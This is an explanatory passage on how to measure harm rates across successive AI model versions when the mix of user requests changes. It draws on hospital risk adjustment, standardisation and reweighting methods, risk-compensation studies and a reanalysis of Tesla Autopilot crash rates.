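Suppose version 1 causes 20 harms per 100,000 ordinary requests and 200 per 100,000 risky ones. Version 2 causes 10 and 250. Its release raises the share of risky requests from 10% to 30%, and nothing else changes. These invented figures give four rates:

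| | Version 1 answers | Version 2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that arrive under version 1 | 38 | 34 |
| Cases that arrive under version 2 | 74 | 82 |

The *fixed-population effect* is the change from swapping the model while the cases stay the same, here 34 − 38 = −4. The people who trained the model need this figure to tell whether training made it safer. A company that builds the model into its own product, for users and tasks that won't change, also needs it, but calculated for its own case mix.

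A regulator, or an executive deciding whether to launch, wants to know whether the release reduced harm in the world. They need the *total release effect*, which includes the changes in use that the release causes. Here it is 82 − 38 = +44, so the release more than doubled the harm rate even though the new model was safer for the old users.

After releasing version 2, the developer may want to know whether its current users would be better off with version 1. The effect among these users is 82 − 74 = +8, so switching back would help them, at least until their requests changed again. This effect has the opposite sign to the fixed-population effect because version 2's users send more of the risky requests, which version 2 handles worse than version 1 does.

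The developer can observe only two of the four rates, 38 and 82. It has to estimate the other two, for instance by reweighting each version's rates by group.

Even a correct estimate of the total effect on the developer's rate may not match the effect on the world. If the people with risky requests had previously taken them to a rival's chatbot, some of the 44 is harm that moved from one company to another. A stricter version could drive the same people away, and the developer's rate would fall without making anyone safer.

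Results for current users may not extend to later ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which both an app's existing users and its potential users react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave in ways that confirm the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. Similarly, a developer that tests a release on its most loyal customers may get results that don't hold for other users.

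### When the season and the model both change the mix

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of cases. A holiday season breaks that assumption. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, therefore combine both kinds of change in one formula:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t$$

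$P_t$ is the part of the distribution that changes over time for outside reasons, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is its weight. Suppose $\alpha_t$ is 0.5 and 10% of the requests in each part were risky at first. If the season raised that share to 40% in $P_t$ and version 2 raised it to 20% in the other part, the observed share overall would be 30%. It would also be 30% if the two increases were swapped, so the observed share alone doesn't show how much of the rise version 2 caused.

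The total release effect differs between these two cases. With the strong season, version 1 would have met 25% risky requests that month and had a harm rate of 65, so the release added 17. With the weak season, version 1 would have met 15% and had a rate of 47, so the release added 35. The simple before-and-after difference is 44 in both cases. Adjusting for the type of request doesn't give the total effect either, because it removes the model's influence on the mix along with the season's. The developer needs to know what version 1's traffic would have looked like in the same weeks, which is one reason to run both versions side by side, ideally with random assignment.

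### Do people take more risks when a system seems safer?

A release can change both who uses the model and how existing users behave. Existing users who trust a new version more may give it harder tasks or stop checking its work. One possible example is that experienced Claude Code users let it act without step-by-step approval about twice as often as beginners did.

Researchers have long studied such reactions to safety equipment under the name *risk compensation*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers with safer cars would drive more aggressively and cancel out the entire benefit. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the idea from HIV research, notes that later work proved his results erroneous. A change in behaviour can also cancel out only part of the benefit.

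Some studies do find that people take more risks. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data to compare the two weeks before and after US mask orders. People spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more, but the study couldn't tell whether transmission rose or fell overall. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* reports on people taking PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV. After starting it, 78% in one group and 41% in another used condoms less, but the study found no independent link between sex without condoms and a rise in other infections.

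By contrast, *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) links laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt to 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. This total effect includes any extra risks that belted drivers took. More reckless driving should also have killed more pedestrians and cyclists. The main estimates show no such increase, but some alternative calculations do, mostly ones that give populous states more weight.

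*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies of risk compensation, the idea that cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet. Eighteen didn't support it, three were mixed, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. Many compared people who wear helmets with people who don't, and helmet wearers may already be more cautious. Only three studies measured the same cyclists without and then with a helmet, and none of these supported risk compensation.

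*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) is one of the two supportive studies. Participants wore an eye tracker attached to either a helmet or a baseball cap, and those in the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task. The helmet couldn't have protected them from anything in the task, so this is weak evidence about how people ride. On masks, *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence either way.

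Driving automation is a closer comparison for AI because people are supposed to supervise it. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. According to Telematics Wire's *IIHS study finds drivers significantly more likely to speed*, 95% of drivers sped with such systems and 77% sped without them. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Safety Institute Finds Adaptive Cruise Control Raises Fatal Crash Risk* (2021) reports a sample of 40 drivers and an estimated 10% increase in fatal crash risk from the added speed. Speed is a mediator here, and the 10% includes only the harm caused by driving faster. Insurance claims suggest that the technology may still reduce crashes overall.

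Attention can also decline with experience. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study in which drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's partial automation. Some did so more as they got used to it. According to IIHS's page of the same title, many Tesla drivers learned the timing of the attention reminders, and some used this to stay distracted for longer.

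The evidence gives developers reason to measure how users react to a new version, particularly how often they check its work, although it doesn't support a general rule that people cancel out safety improvements. An evaluation that holds the amount of checking fixed would miss any harm that results from users checking less.

### Two correct analyses of the same accounts

Analysts can also disagree about whether to adjust for where each group started. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederic Lord imagined a university that weighed its students in September and June to study the effects of its dining-hall food. Neither the men's nor the women's average weight changed. One statistician concluded that the food's effect didn't differ between the sexes. Another compared men and women who had weighed the same in September and found that the men were heavier in June. Both had calculated correctly, and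 their disagreement became known as *Lord's paradox*.

The same thing could happen with two model versions. Suppose a developer moves some business accounts to version 2 and keeps the others on version 1. The accounts that move average 60 harms per 100,000 conversations both before and after the move, and the others average 20 in both periods. One analyst sees no change in either group and concludes that the new version made no difference.

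A second analyst compares accounts that all started at 40 harms per 100,000. Accounts tend to drift towards their own set's average, say by half the distance. An account at 40 that moved to version 2 therefore ends at about 50, and one that stayed on version 1 ends at about 30. The second analyst concludes that version 2 causes 20 more harms per 100,000.

Many commentators hold that Lord's statisticians answered different questions. Pearl argued in 2016 that the first estimated the total effect of sex on weight gain, and the second the direct effect, which leaves out any effect that comes through starting weight. Tennant, Tomova and colleagues argue instead, in *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (2023), that both methods can address the same question, but that outside randomised experiments they typically err in opposite directions. Comparing changes can shrink a real effect or reverse its sign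 if the starting value is related to who gets the treatment. Adjusting for the starting value can exaggerate the effect if that value is partly due to chance.

Luck may well explain the second analyst's result. An account that usually has a rate of 60 may have started at 40 because of one quiet month, and would have gone back up under either version. Averaging several earlier months, as Tennant and colleagues suggest for noisy starting values, would reduce this error. If averaging removed most of the gap of 20, version 2 probably didn't cause it.

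### Can a developer blame its users for any bad trend?

These distinctions let a developer choose its conclusion. If the harm rate rises, the developer can say that riskier users arrived, adjust for them and announce an improvement. If the rate falls because many easy requests came in, the developer can publish the raw figure. Each calculation may be correct, but outsiders would see only the one that makes the model look better.

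The best protection is for the developer to state, before anyone sees the harm counts, which effect it will report, which variables it will adjust for, and why the release couldn't have changed those variables. It then can't change these choices after a bad result. It could still pick the most convenient effect at the start, for example by choosing the fixed-population effect when it knows that the new version will attract riskier requests. Committing to report all three effects makes that harder.

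Outsiders can also check a claim that the users changed for reasons unrelated to the release. If the holidays brought more personal conversations, a similar increase should have appeared the previous December and in any older version that was still running. If risky requests rose only in the new version, and the developer hadn't changed its routing or access rules, the season is unlikely to explain the rise.

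## How does risk adjustment work, and how would it apply to model versions?

Once a developer has chosen which effect to report and which variables to adjust for, it could calculate the effect using *risk adjustment*, a standard procedure that hospital statisticians use to correct outcome rates for differences in case mix. The developer could follow the same steps with version 1 in place of the average hospital.

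### From admissions to expected deaths

Risk adjustment starts with choosing an outcome. NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), which reports England's official hospital death figures, counts patients who die in hospital or within 30 days of leaving. Including those 30 days stops a hospital from improving its figures by sending dying patients home.

The next step is to choose the risk factors, which have to describe patients as they arrive. National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0230*, which covers deaths after heart attacks, describes adjusting for patients' conditions at admission and then evaluating outcomes. The SHMI's risk factors include whether the admission was planned, because planned admissions tend to have lower death rates than emergencies (NHS England, 2025).

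The third step is a model that turns these factors into a probability of death. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) describes the Dutch system, which covers 50 groups of diagnoses. Each group has its own *logistic regression*, a formula that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several characteristics, here including age, sex, urgency, other illnesses and social deprivation. The researchers fitted the 50 models to about four million admissions.

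Finally, the statisticians add up the probabilities for all of a hospital's patients to get the expected number of deaths. Dividing the observed deaths by this number gives the *O/E ratio*. Shahian (2015) describes the expected number as what would have happened if an "average" hospital had cared for these patients.

In the year to March 2026, the 118 English hospital trusts in the SHMI recorded about 282,000 deaths after 9.3 million discharges. Eleven trusts had more deaths than expected, eight had fewer, and 99 were within the expected range. NHS England treats a high ratio as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation and warns that the SHMI does not measure quality of care.

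### What a conversation brings with it

For a language model, the equivalent of admission is the moment just before its first reply. Risk factors can include what the user has written by then and what the developer already knows about the account, but anything later may depend on which version replied.

| Feature | Can it serve as a risk factor? |
|---|---|
| Topic, language and signs of distress in the opening message | Yes |
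| Attached files | Yes |
| App or API, country, subscription plan | Yes, unless the release changed who has access |
| Number of sessions before the release | Yes |
| Permissions at the start of the session | Only if the user set them before the release, since people may give more freedom to a version they trust |
| Number of turns, later topics, complaints, approvals given along the way | No |

Adjusting for conversation length can hide harm that a version causes by prolonging conversations. Suppose short conversations lead to 10 harms per 100,000 and long ones to 100, whichever version is replying. Both versions receive identical opening messages, but version 2 keeps people talking, so 30% of its conversations are long, compared with 10% of version 1's. Version 1 therefore has 19 harms per 100,000 conversations and version 2 has 37. An analyst who adjusts for length would expect 37 from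 version 2, observe 37, and report no difference, although version 2 nearly doubled the harm rate.

The same error can enter through the labels. If a classifier reads the whole transcript to decide whether a conversation is about coding or personal advice, the model's replies influence the label. The classifier should therefore see only the opening message. However, the analyst can learn almost nothing from an opening message like "hi", and the kinds of people who open that way may differ between versions.

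A feature recorded early enough can still be a bad one to adjust for, as the example of help-page visits showed. And if the release itself attracts riskier opening messages, adjusting for them leaves out that part of the release's total effect.

### Two ways to standardise

*Standardisation* recomputes rates as if both versions had met the same case mix. The direct method keeps each version's own harm rates and applies them to a reference mix $p^*(s)$:

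$$D_v=\sum_s p^*(s)\,h_v(s)$$

The indirect method keeps each version's own mix and applies reference harm rates $h^*(s)$ to it, which gives the expected rate $E_v$. The O/E ratio compares the observed rate with it:

$$E_v=\sum_s p_v(s)\,h^*(s),\qquad \mathrm{O/E}_v=\frac{\sum_s p_v(s)\,h_v(s)}{E_v}$$

These formulas again assume a perfect grader. They use rates instead of the numbers of deaths that hospitals use, but the ratio is the same because the number of cases cancels.

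In the example with coding and personal advice, the observed rate was 48 per 100,000 for version 1 and 79 for version 2. The direct method applies version 2's harm rates to version 1's mix, giving 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 150 = 36.4, which is 24% below version 1's rate. The indirect method applies version 1's harm rates to version 2's mix, giving an expected rate of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 200 = 105. Version 2's O/E ratio is 79/105, or 0.75, so it caused 25% less harm than version 1 would have on the same conversations.

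The two methods nearly agree here, but they describe different users. With version 1 as the reference, the direct method gives the fixed-population effect for the old users, while the O/E ratio compares the new users' outcomes with those expected under version 1. In the earlier example of a release that attracted risky requests, the direct comparison is 34/38, or 0.89, and the O/E ratio is 82/74, or 1.11. Version 2 is therefore 11% safer than version 1 for the old users and 11% more dangerous for the new users.

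### Why two O/E ratios can't be compared with each other

A small rearrangement shows how the case mix remains in the O/E ratio:

$$\mathrm{O/E}_v=\sum_s w_v(s)\,\frac{h_v(s)}{h^*(s)},\qquad w_v(s)=\frac{p_v(s)\,h^*(s)}{E_v}$$

The overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratios in each group. Each group's weight is its share of expected harms, which depends on the version's own mix. For version 2, the ratio is 0.80 in coding and 0.75 in advice, and advice accounts for 95% of the expected harms, so the overall ratio is close to 0.75. A change of mix alone can change the overall ratio unless the ratio is the same in every group.

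Pouw and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary hospitals that give identical care. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, compared with 6% and 2% nationally. Each hospital admits 5,000 patients, but 20% of hospital A's are urgent, compared with 80% of hospital B's. Hospital A has 190 deaths, compared with 140 expected from the national rates, and hospital B has 160, compared with 260 expected. On the usual scale, where 100 means that deaths match the expected number, A scores 136 and B scores 61.

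Something similar could happen with a series of models. Suppose versions 2 and 3 both have harm rates of 20 for coding and 150 for advice, and the developer compares each with version 1, whose rates were 10 and 200. If half of version 2's conversations are about coding, its O/E ratio is 85/105, or 0.81. If 90% of version 3's conversations are about coding, its ratio is 33/29, or 1.14. A chart of O/E ratios by version would show safety getting much worse from version 2 to version 3, even though the two are equally safe.

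How much this matters depends on how much the mixes differ. In the Dutch data, the effect of urgency differed between hospitals in 19 of the 50 diagnosis models. Yet when Pouw and colleagues gave all 61 hospitals the average share of urgent patients, no score changed by more than 5.5%, and no hospital moved into or out of the normal range. Giving them the average distribution of other illnesses had a larger effect. Eight hospitals changed category, and one hospital's score rose from 95 to 123, dropping it from 23rd place to 57th. When the researchers instead gave each hospital the illness distribution of one other hospital, 35 of the 61 could change category.

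The share of urgent patients in the Dutch hospitals ranged from 38% to 76%. The mix of cases can differ far more between model versions, because a router may send every distress case to one of them. NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* rules out using the SHMI to compare trusts directly or rank them, and a developer should treat observed-to-expected (O/E) ratios for successive versions with the same caution. To compare versions 2 and 3, the developer can apply both versions' harm rates to the same mix of cases, or use version 2's rates as the reference for version 3.

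### When one version never saw a kind of case

Direct standardisation avoids this problem, but it needs a harm rate for every group in the reference mix. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, give an example with one hospital that treats everyone and another that admits no children. For every kind of patient they both treat, the second has a death rate 20% higher:

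| | Children (25% of patients nationally) | Adults (50%) | Elderly (25%) | Standardised deaths per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Hospital 2 | none treated | 12 | 24 | 12 |

The second hospital appears 20% better because the sum leaves out the children. Rescaling its weights to add up to 100% raises its rate to 16, which is still only 7% worse than the first hospital's. The fair comparison leaves children out for both hospitals.

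Risk adjustment requires *overlap*, which means that both hospitals treated, or could have treated, every kind of patient in the comparison. Comparisons of model versions can easily fail this condition. When a biology request triggers Fable 5's classifiers, Fable 5 passes it to another model, so its record contains none of its own answers to such requests. No adjustment can estimate from that record how safely Fable 5 would answer them. The developer should limit the comparison to the kinds of requests that both versions answered and report what share of harms this leaves out.

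Overlap can also exist across a group of providers but be missing between two of them. *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes* (Shahian and Normand, 2008) examined 4,393 heart bypass operations at 14 hospitals in Massachusetts. Each hospital's patients were similar enough to those of the other 13 combined, but some pairs of hospitals had patients too different for a direct comparison. A developer that runs several models could likewise find that the users and tasks of a small, cheap model differ too much from those of its strongest model to compare the two directly.

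Some gaps arise only because the groups are too narrow. In English data on 6 million admissions to 146 hospitals, every hospital lacked patients for some of the more than 5,000 combinations of risk factors. Nicholl and colleagues sorted patients by their predicted risk of death, regardless of which factors produced it, into 20 bands with about equal numbers of deaths, and standardised across the bands. Two of the eight worst hospitals under conventional direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under the new method. The new method's results closely matched the O/E ratios.

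A developer with hundreds of conversation labels could do the same. But a band might then contain coding sessions and medical questions that were equally risky under version 1. If version 2 improved only the medical answers, its rate in that band would again depend on the share of medical questions. The bands work best for a first comparison, followed by separate figures for the kinds of conversation that matter most.

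### Regression and reweighting

Regression is another way to handle many risk factors. *The Importance of Integrating Clinical Relevance and Statistical Significance*, a study of the Swedish Stroke Register, fits one logistic regression to all patients, with a term for each hospital. It then estimates what share of all patients would die or be left dependent on others if they all received the care of a given hospital. For two model versions, the equation would be

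$$\log\frac{P(\text{harm})}{1-P(\text{harm})}=\beta_0+\beta^\top x+\psi V$$

Here $x$ contains the features of the opening message, $V$ is 1 for version 2 and 0 for version 1, and $\psi$ measures the difference between the versions. The analyst predicts every conversation's risk twice, first with $V = 0$ and then with $V = 1$, and averages the predictions for each version. The difference between the two averages is the adjusted effect for those conversations.

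This equation assumes that version 2 multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor for every kind of request, which is unlikely if its training targeted a particular area, such as mental health. The analyst can relax the assumption by adding terms that combine $V$ with features in $x$. More seriously, the equation produces predictions even without overlap. If version 1 never answered biology questions, the software still estimates version 1's odds of harm on them, based on its answers to other questions.

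Reweighting makes such gaps easier to see. The *propensity score* $e(x)$ is the probability that a conversation with features $x$ went to version 2. The analyst can estimate it by training a classifier to predict from the opening message which version handled a conversation. The analyst then weights each version 2 conversation by $(1-e(x))/e(x)$, so that conversations typical of version 1's traffic count for more.

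If both versions in the coding-and-advice example had the same number of conversations, the propensity would be 50/130 for coding and 50/70 for advice. The weights would be 1.6 for coding and 0.4 for advice, and version 2's reweighted rate would be 0.5 × 1.6 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 150 = 36.4. Direct standardisation gives the same answer, but the classifier can also be used when there are too many features to sort conversations into groups.

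When overlap is poor, the weights become very large. If version 1 handled 50,000 conversations of some kind and version 2 handled only 1,000, each of those version 2 conversations has a weight of 50. A single harmful reply counts as 50, so the result depends heavily on luck. Shahian and Normand used propensity scores to check whether hospitals had comparable patients, and a developer could likewise publish the distribution of scores before any harm rates.

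### Judging every version on the same template

Hospital managers may find weights hard to interpret. *Template matching*, which Silber and colleagues introduced in 2014, replaces them with a fixed list of patients. In the original demonstration, the template had 300 representative surgical patients. From each of 217 US hospitals, an algorithm picked the 300 patients who most resembled those in the template. The hospitals could then compare death rates and costs directly, because the patients being compared were similar. Silber and colleagues also tried drawing the template from a single hospital's patients, so that it could see how similar hospitals did with cases like its own.

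In *Developing a template matching algorithm for benchmarking hospital performance*, Molling, Vincent and colleagues (2020) wrote that they knew of no healthcare system that had put the method into operation. It would be useful for a series of models, though, because a developer that fixes the template once can compare version 5 with version 2 as fairly as with version 4, which a chain of O/E ratios doesn't allow.

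The template would have to be much larger than a hospital's. About 3% of English hospital stays end in a death that the SHMI counts, so a template of 300 stays would include about nine deaths. At version 1's harm rate of 48 per 100,000, 300 conversations would include an average of 0.14 harms, and the developer would need more than 200,000 conversations to expect 100 harms. The developer could instead fill the template mostly with risky conversations, then weight the results by how common each kind of conversation is in real use. The template also goes out of date, because one made before a product could run commands would contain no sessions in which it runs them.

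### Methods from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually start from a different problem, in which a model performs worse in a new place than where it was trained. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts from census data whether people have jobs. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The drop could have several causes, each calling for a different remedy. Maryland might have more people of the kinds the model already often got wrong, similar people might be more or less likely to have jobs there, or Maryland might have kinds of people who were rare in the training data.

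Their method measures all three by way of a shared population $S$, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both places. The same algebra works for two versions of a model:

$$R_2-R_1=\underbrace{\sum_s [S(s)-p_1(s)]\,h_1(s)}_{\text{old mix to shared mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_s S(s)\,[h_2(s)-h_1(s)]}_{\text{change on shared cases}}+\underbrace{\sum_s [p_2(s)-S(s)]\,h_2(s)}_{\text{shared mix to new mix}}$$

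Cai and colleagues make $S(s)$ proportional to $p_1p_2/(p_1+p_2)$. In the coding-and-advice example, the shared population is 68% coding and 32% advice. The three terms are +22.2, −17.2 and +26.0, which sum to the observed increase of 31. Under Kitagawa's formula, the better answers account for a similar reduction, 18.8.

The shared population helps when overlap is poor, because a kind of case that only one version met has zero weight in $S$ and can't affect the middle term. With equal traffic, the analyst can produce $S$ by weighting version 1's conversations by $e$ and version 2's by $1-e$, so no weight exceeds 1. But the middle term then describes a mixture of users that neither version served. It also includes any other change in how similar-looking cases turn out, such as the effect of a new filter.

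In 2023, Zhang and colleagues published a method that divides a performance change among more than two causes. It uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. The analyst switches the causes from old to new one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. With only two causes, case mix and harm rates, this gives the same answer as Kitagawa's method. Switching the mix first adds 57.0 and switching it second adds 42.6, which average 49.8. If a release changed the case mix, the model and the filter, there would be six orders to average. The method divides the change fairly by a stated rule, but the analyst needs to know how the variables influence one another. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) object in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* that these influences are often unknown in practice.

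Their own method, SHIFT, looks for groups of users whose loss of performance is hidden by an average. In their example, a hospital algorithm's accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 83% in another, a small drop that may hide a large one for some patients. The analyst first chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss of performance that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether any group above that size had a loss above that amount. It tests separately for losses due to changes in who the patients are and losses due to changes in how well the algorithm does on similar patients. If a test finds such a group, a second stage checks whether a change in just a few variables would explain the loss.

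Such a test could help a developer with hundreds of possible splits because, unlike picking the worst-looking group by eye, it accounts for how many groups were searched. But the second stage keeps every explanation that the data fail to reject, so with little data it keeps many wrong ones. Harms from language models are so rare that even a large dataset may contain too few to rule those out. In a million conversations with version 1's overall rate of harm, a group with 1% of the traffic would have about five harmful conversations.

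Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, address the replacement of one model by another directly. They ask how much a new model, trained on newer data, could change performance on the old population. For harm rates, this is the fixed-population effect, $R(1,2)-R(1,1)$ in the earlier notation. TRACE limits its size with four terms:

$$|R(1,2)-R(1,1)|\le G_1+G_2+D+C$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the gaps between each model's performance on its training sample and on the population the sample came from. $D$ is the difference between the two models' performance, each measured on its own training sample. $C$ is how much the new model's performance differs between the old and new populations. A large $C$ suggests a change in users. A large $D$ may come from either the data or the retraining, and TRACE then separates these two causes. The method assumes that the correct answer to a given input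 hasn't changed.

In tests on synthetic data and images, a simplified score from TRACE closely tracked the actual change in performance. A developer might use such a score to decide which updates need the most testing. As a measure of harm, the bound has two weaknesses. It limits only the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether the new version is better or worse. It is also far too loose for rare events. The bound includes an allowance for chance equal to $2M\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss, $n$ the sample size and $\delta$ the accepted risk of error. With a maximum loss of 1, a million cases and a 5% risk, that allowance alone is about 300 per 100,000, six times version 1's harm rate.

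### Tesla's Autopilot, adjusted for roads and drivers

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) applied this kind of adjustment to a deployed AI system, Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The paper reanalysed the quarterly crash rates Tesla published for July 2018 to March 2021. It compared Autopilot with manual driving in Teslas whose other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, were on. On average, the crash rate per mile was 43% lower with Autopilot.

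Drivers also used Autopilot mostly on easier roads. In a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of manual miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. A national study that recorded ordinary drivers found about twice as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

Tesla didn't publish separate crash rates by road type, so Goodall estimated them using the national ratio of non-freeway to freeway crash rates, 2.01. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, with 93% of its miles on freeways. Applying the ratio gives about 22.3 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. The national study had 28% of its miles on freeways, and at that mix Autopilot's rate becomes 38.6. The same calculation raises the manual driving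 rate only from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's crash rate that quarter was therefore 51% lower than the manual rate before the adjustment and 22% lower after it.

The average advantage over all eleven quarters fell from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot did worse than manual driving. Adjusting for age as well raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%, because Tesla's owners included few young drivers, who crash most. Goodall had only one age profile for all Tesla owners, so this adjustment matters for comparisons with the general public but can't show whether Autopilot's users were older or younger than those driving manually.

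The 10% depends heavily on the borrowed ratio. Autopilot's adjusted crash rate should be higher if leaving the freeway raises its crash rate more than a human driver's, and lower if it raises it less. Goodall also lists conditions he couldn't adjust for. For example, drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, which leaves it with the safer stretches. Even so, the reanalysis shows that road type alone could account for most of the published advantage.

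*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that in January 2023 Tesla had revised its past figures and merged two groups of manual driving, with and without active safety features, into one. For the first quarter of 2021, the original rates were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without them. The new combined rate was 101.6, as if almost no one had driven with the features on, even though automatic emergency braking turns on every time a Tesla starts. Against the new baseline, Autopilot's unadjusted advantage for that quarter is 79% instead of 51%. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and events that didn't meet its definition of a crash, but Goodall could not determine from the published figures why the manual rate had risen so much.

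## Why did critics of hospital league tables distrust adjusted figures?

People have argued over how to count outcomes for as long as there have been hospital statistics. In the 1863 edition of *Notes on Hospitals*, the nursing reformer Florence Nightingale printed a table of death rates at 106 English hospitals. It listed mortality as 90.84% at 24 London hospitals and 39.41% at 25 county and other provincial hospitals. According to a February 1864 review, also titled *Notes On Hospitals*, high death rates had first led her to look for defects in hospitals.

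The table calculated the London figure by dividing a year's deaths by the number of patients in hospital on a single day, so it didn't mean that nine in ten patients died. If ten patients use a bed over a year and one dies, the death rate is 10% per patient but 100% by this method. Doctors objected to the calculation in the medical press and pointed out that London hospitals took sicker patients. Modern statisticians developed risk adjustment to account for differences in illness, but critics then found fault with the adjustment.

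### Patients who become sicker on paper

New York State began collecting data on heart bypass surgery in 1989 and soon published death rates for each hospital. In a 1994 article, Hannan and colleagues reported that mortality after the operation fell by 21%, from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992, while risk-adjusted mortality fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The adjusted drop was larger because hospitals were reporting sicker patients. The two drops imply that the expected death rate rose by about a third in three years.

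Green and Wintfeld doubted the adjusted figures in a 1995 article. Between 1989 and 1991, the reported share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%, and the share with heart failure from 1.7% to 7.6%. Changes this large in two years suggest that hospitals were recording more conditions, though surgeons may also have begun to operate on somewhat sicker people. Hospitals had a reason to record more, since every extra condition raised their expected deaths.

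Better recording can't explain the whole improvement. Peterson and colleagues found in 1998 that unadjusted deaths among older patients within 30 days of bypass surgery had fallen by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reports that New York had the lowest risk-adjusted bypass mortality of any state in 1992. But unadjusted deaths also fall if surgeons stop operating on the sickest patients, and critics suspected that this was happening too.

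A similar dispute followed a US law of March 2010 on hospital readmissions. From October 2012, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, fined hospitals if, after adjustment for risk, too many patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia were readmitted within 30 days. Adjusted readmissions fell fastest between the law's passage and the first fines. According to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues attributed 63% of the reported reduction to how hospitals coded diagnoses.

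Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found that a change in the electronic claim format lowered adjusted readmission rates without any cheating by hospitals. Until the end of 2010, hospitals could list at most nine or ten diagnoses on a claim. A new format raised the limit to 25, and most hospitals switched to it in January 2011. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. In January, 70% listed eleven or more. Patients therefore looked sicker on paper, so expected readmissions rose and the adjusted rate fell.

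To remove this effect, Ody and colleagues recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. After the law passed, the yearly decline sped up by 1.04 percentage points with all diagnoses included, but by 0.54 points, or 48% less, with nine. That still left an extra drop of 1.35 points over 30 months. However, readmissions fell by a similar proportion at hospitals and for conditions that the fines didn't cover, so either the programme had no effect or it improved care well beyond its targets.

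The way a hospital records patients' conditions can also make it look worse. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, examined a Shropshire trust whose ratio of observed to expected deaths, multiplied by 100, had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. They plotted the two numbers separately and found that observed deaths were stable but expected deaths had fallen. The most likely reason was that coders at one of the trust's two hospitals had begun to record fewer conditions per patient.

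A developer that labels conversations automatically could make the same mistake when it improves the labels. Suppose 2% of conversations involve a user in distress and lead to 1,000 harms per 100,000 conversations, while the rest lead to 10. Version 1's classifier detects only half of the distress cases. The reference rates are then 1,000 for conversations with the label and 20 for those without it, which include the missed cases. Version 2's classifier detects every case. If nothing else changes, the expected rate becomes 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 20 = 39.6, but the observed rate is still 29.8. The O/E ratio falls to 0.75, so the model appears 25% safer even though it hasn't changed.

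Ody and colleagues could only discard the extra diagnoses, because nobody could add missing ones to old claims. A developer that has kept its old conversations can run the new classifier on them and recalculate the reference rates. It should also plot observed and expected harms separately, as Mohammed and Stevens did. If the O/E ratio fell only because expected harms rose, the developer should check the labels before crediting the model with the improvement.

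### When relabelling improves every group

New labels can mislead even an analyst who calculates no expected rates. In *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The 1977 group had higher six-month survival overall and in each of the three main stages of the disease.

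Doctors in 1977 had new scans that revealed secondary tumours earlier doctors would have missed, so they put patients with these tumours in a bad stage instead of a good one. These patients had worse prospects than the others in the good stage but better prospects than the others in the bad stage, so moving them raised survival in both. This is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the comedian that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

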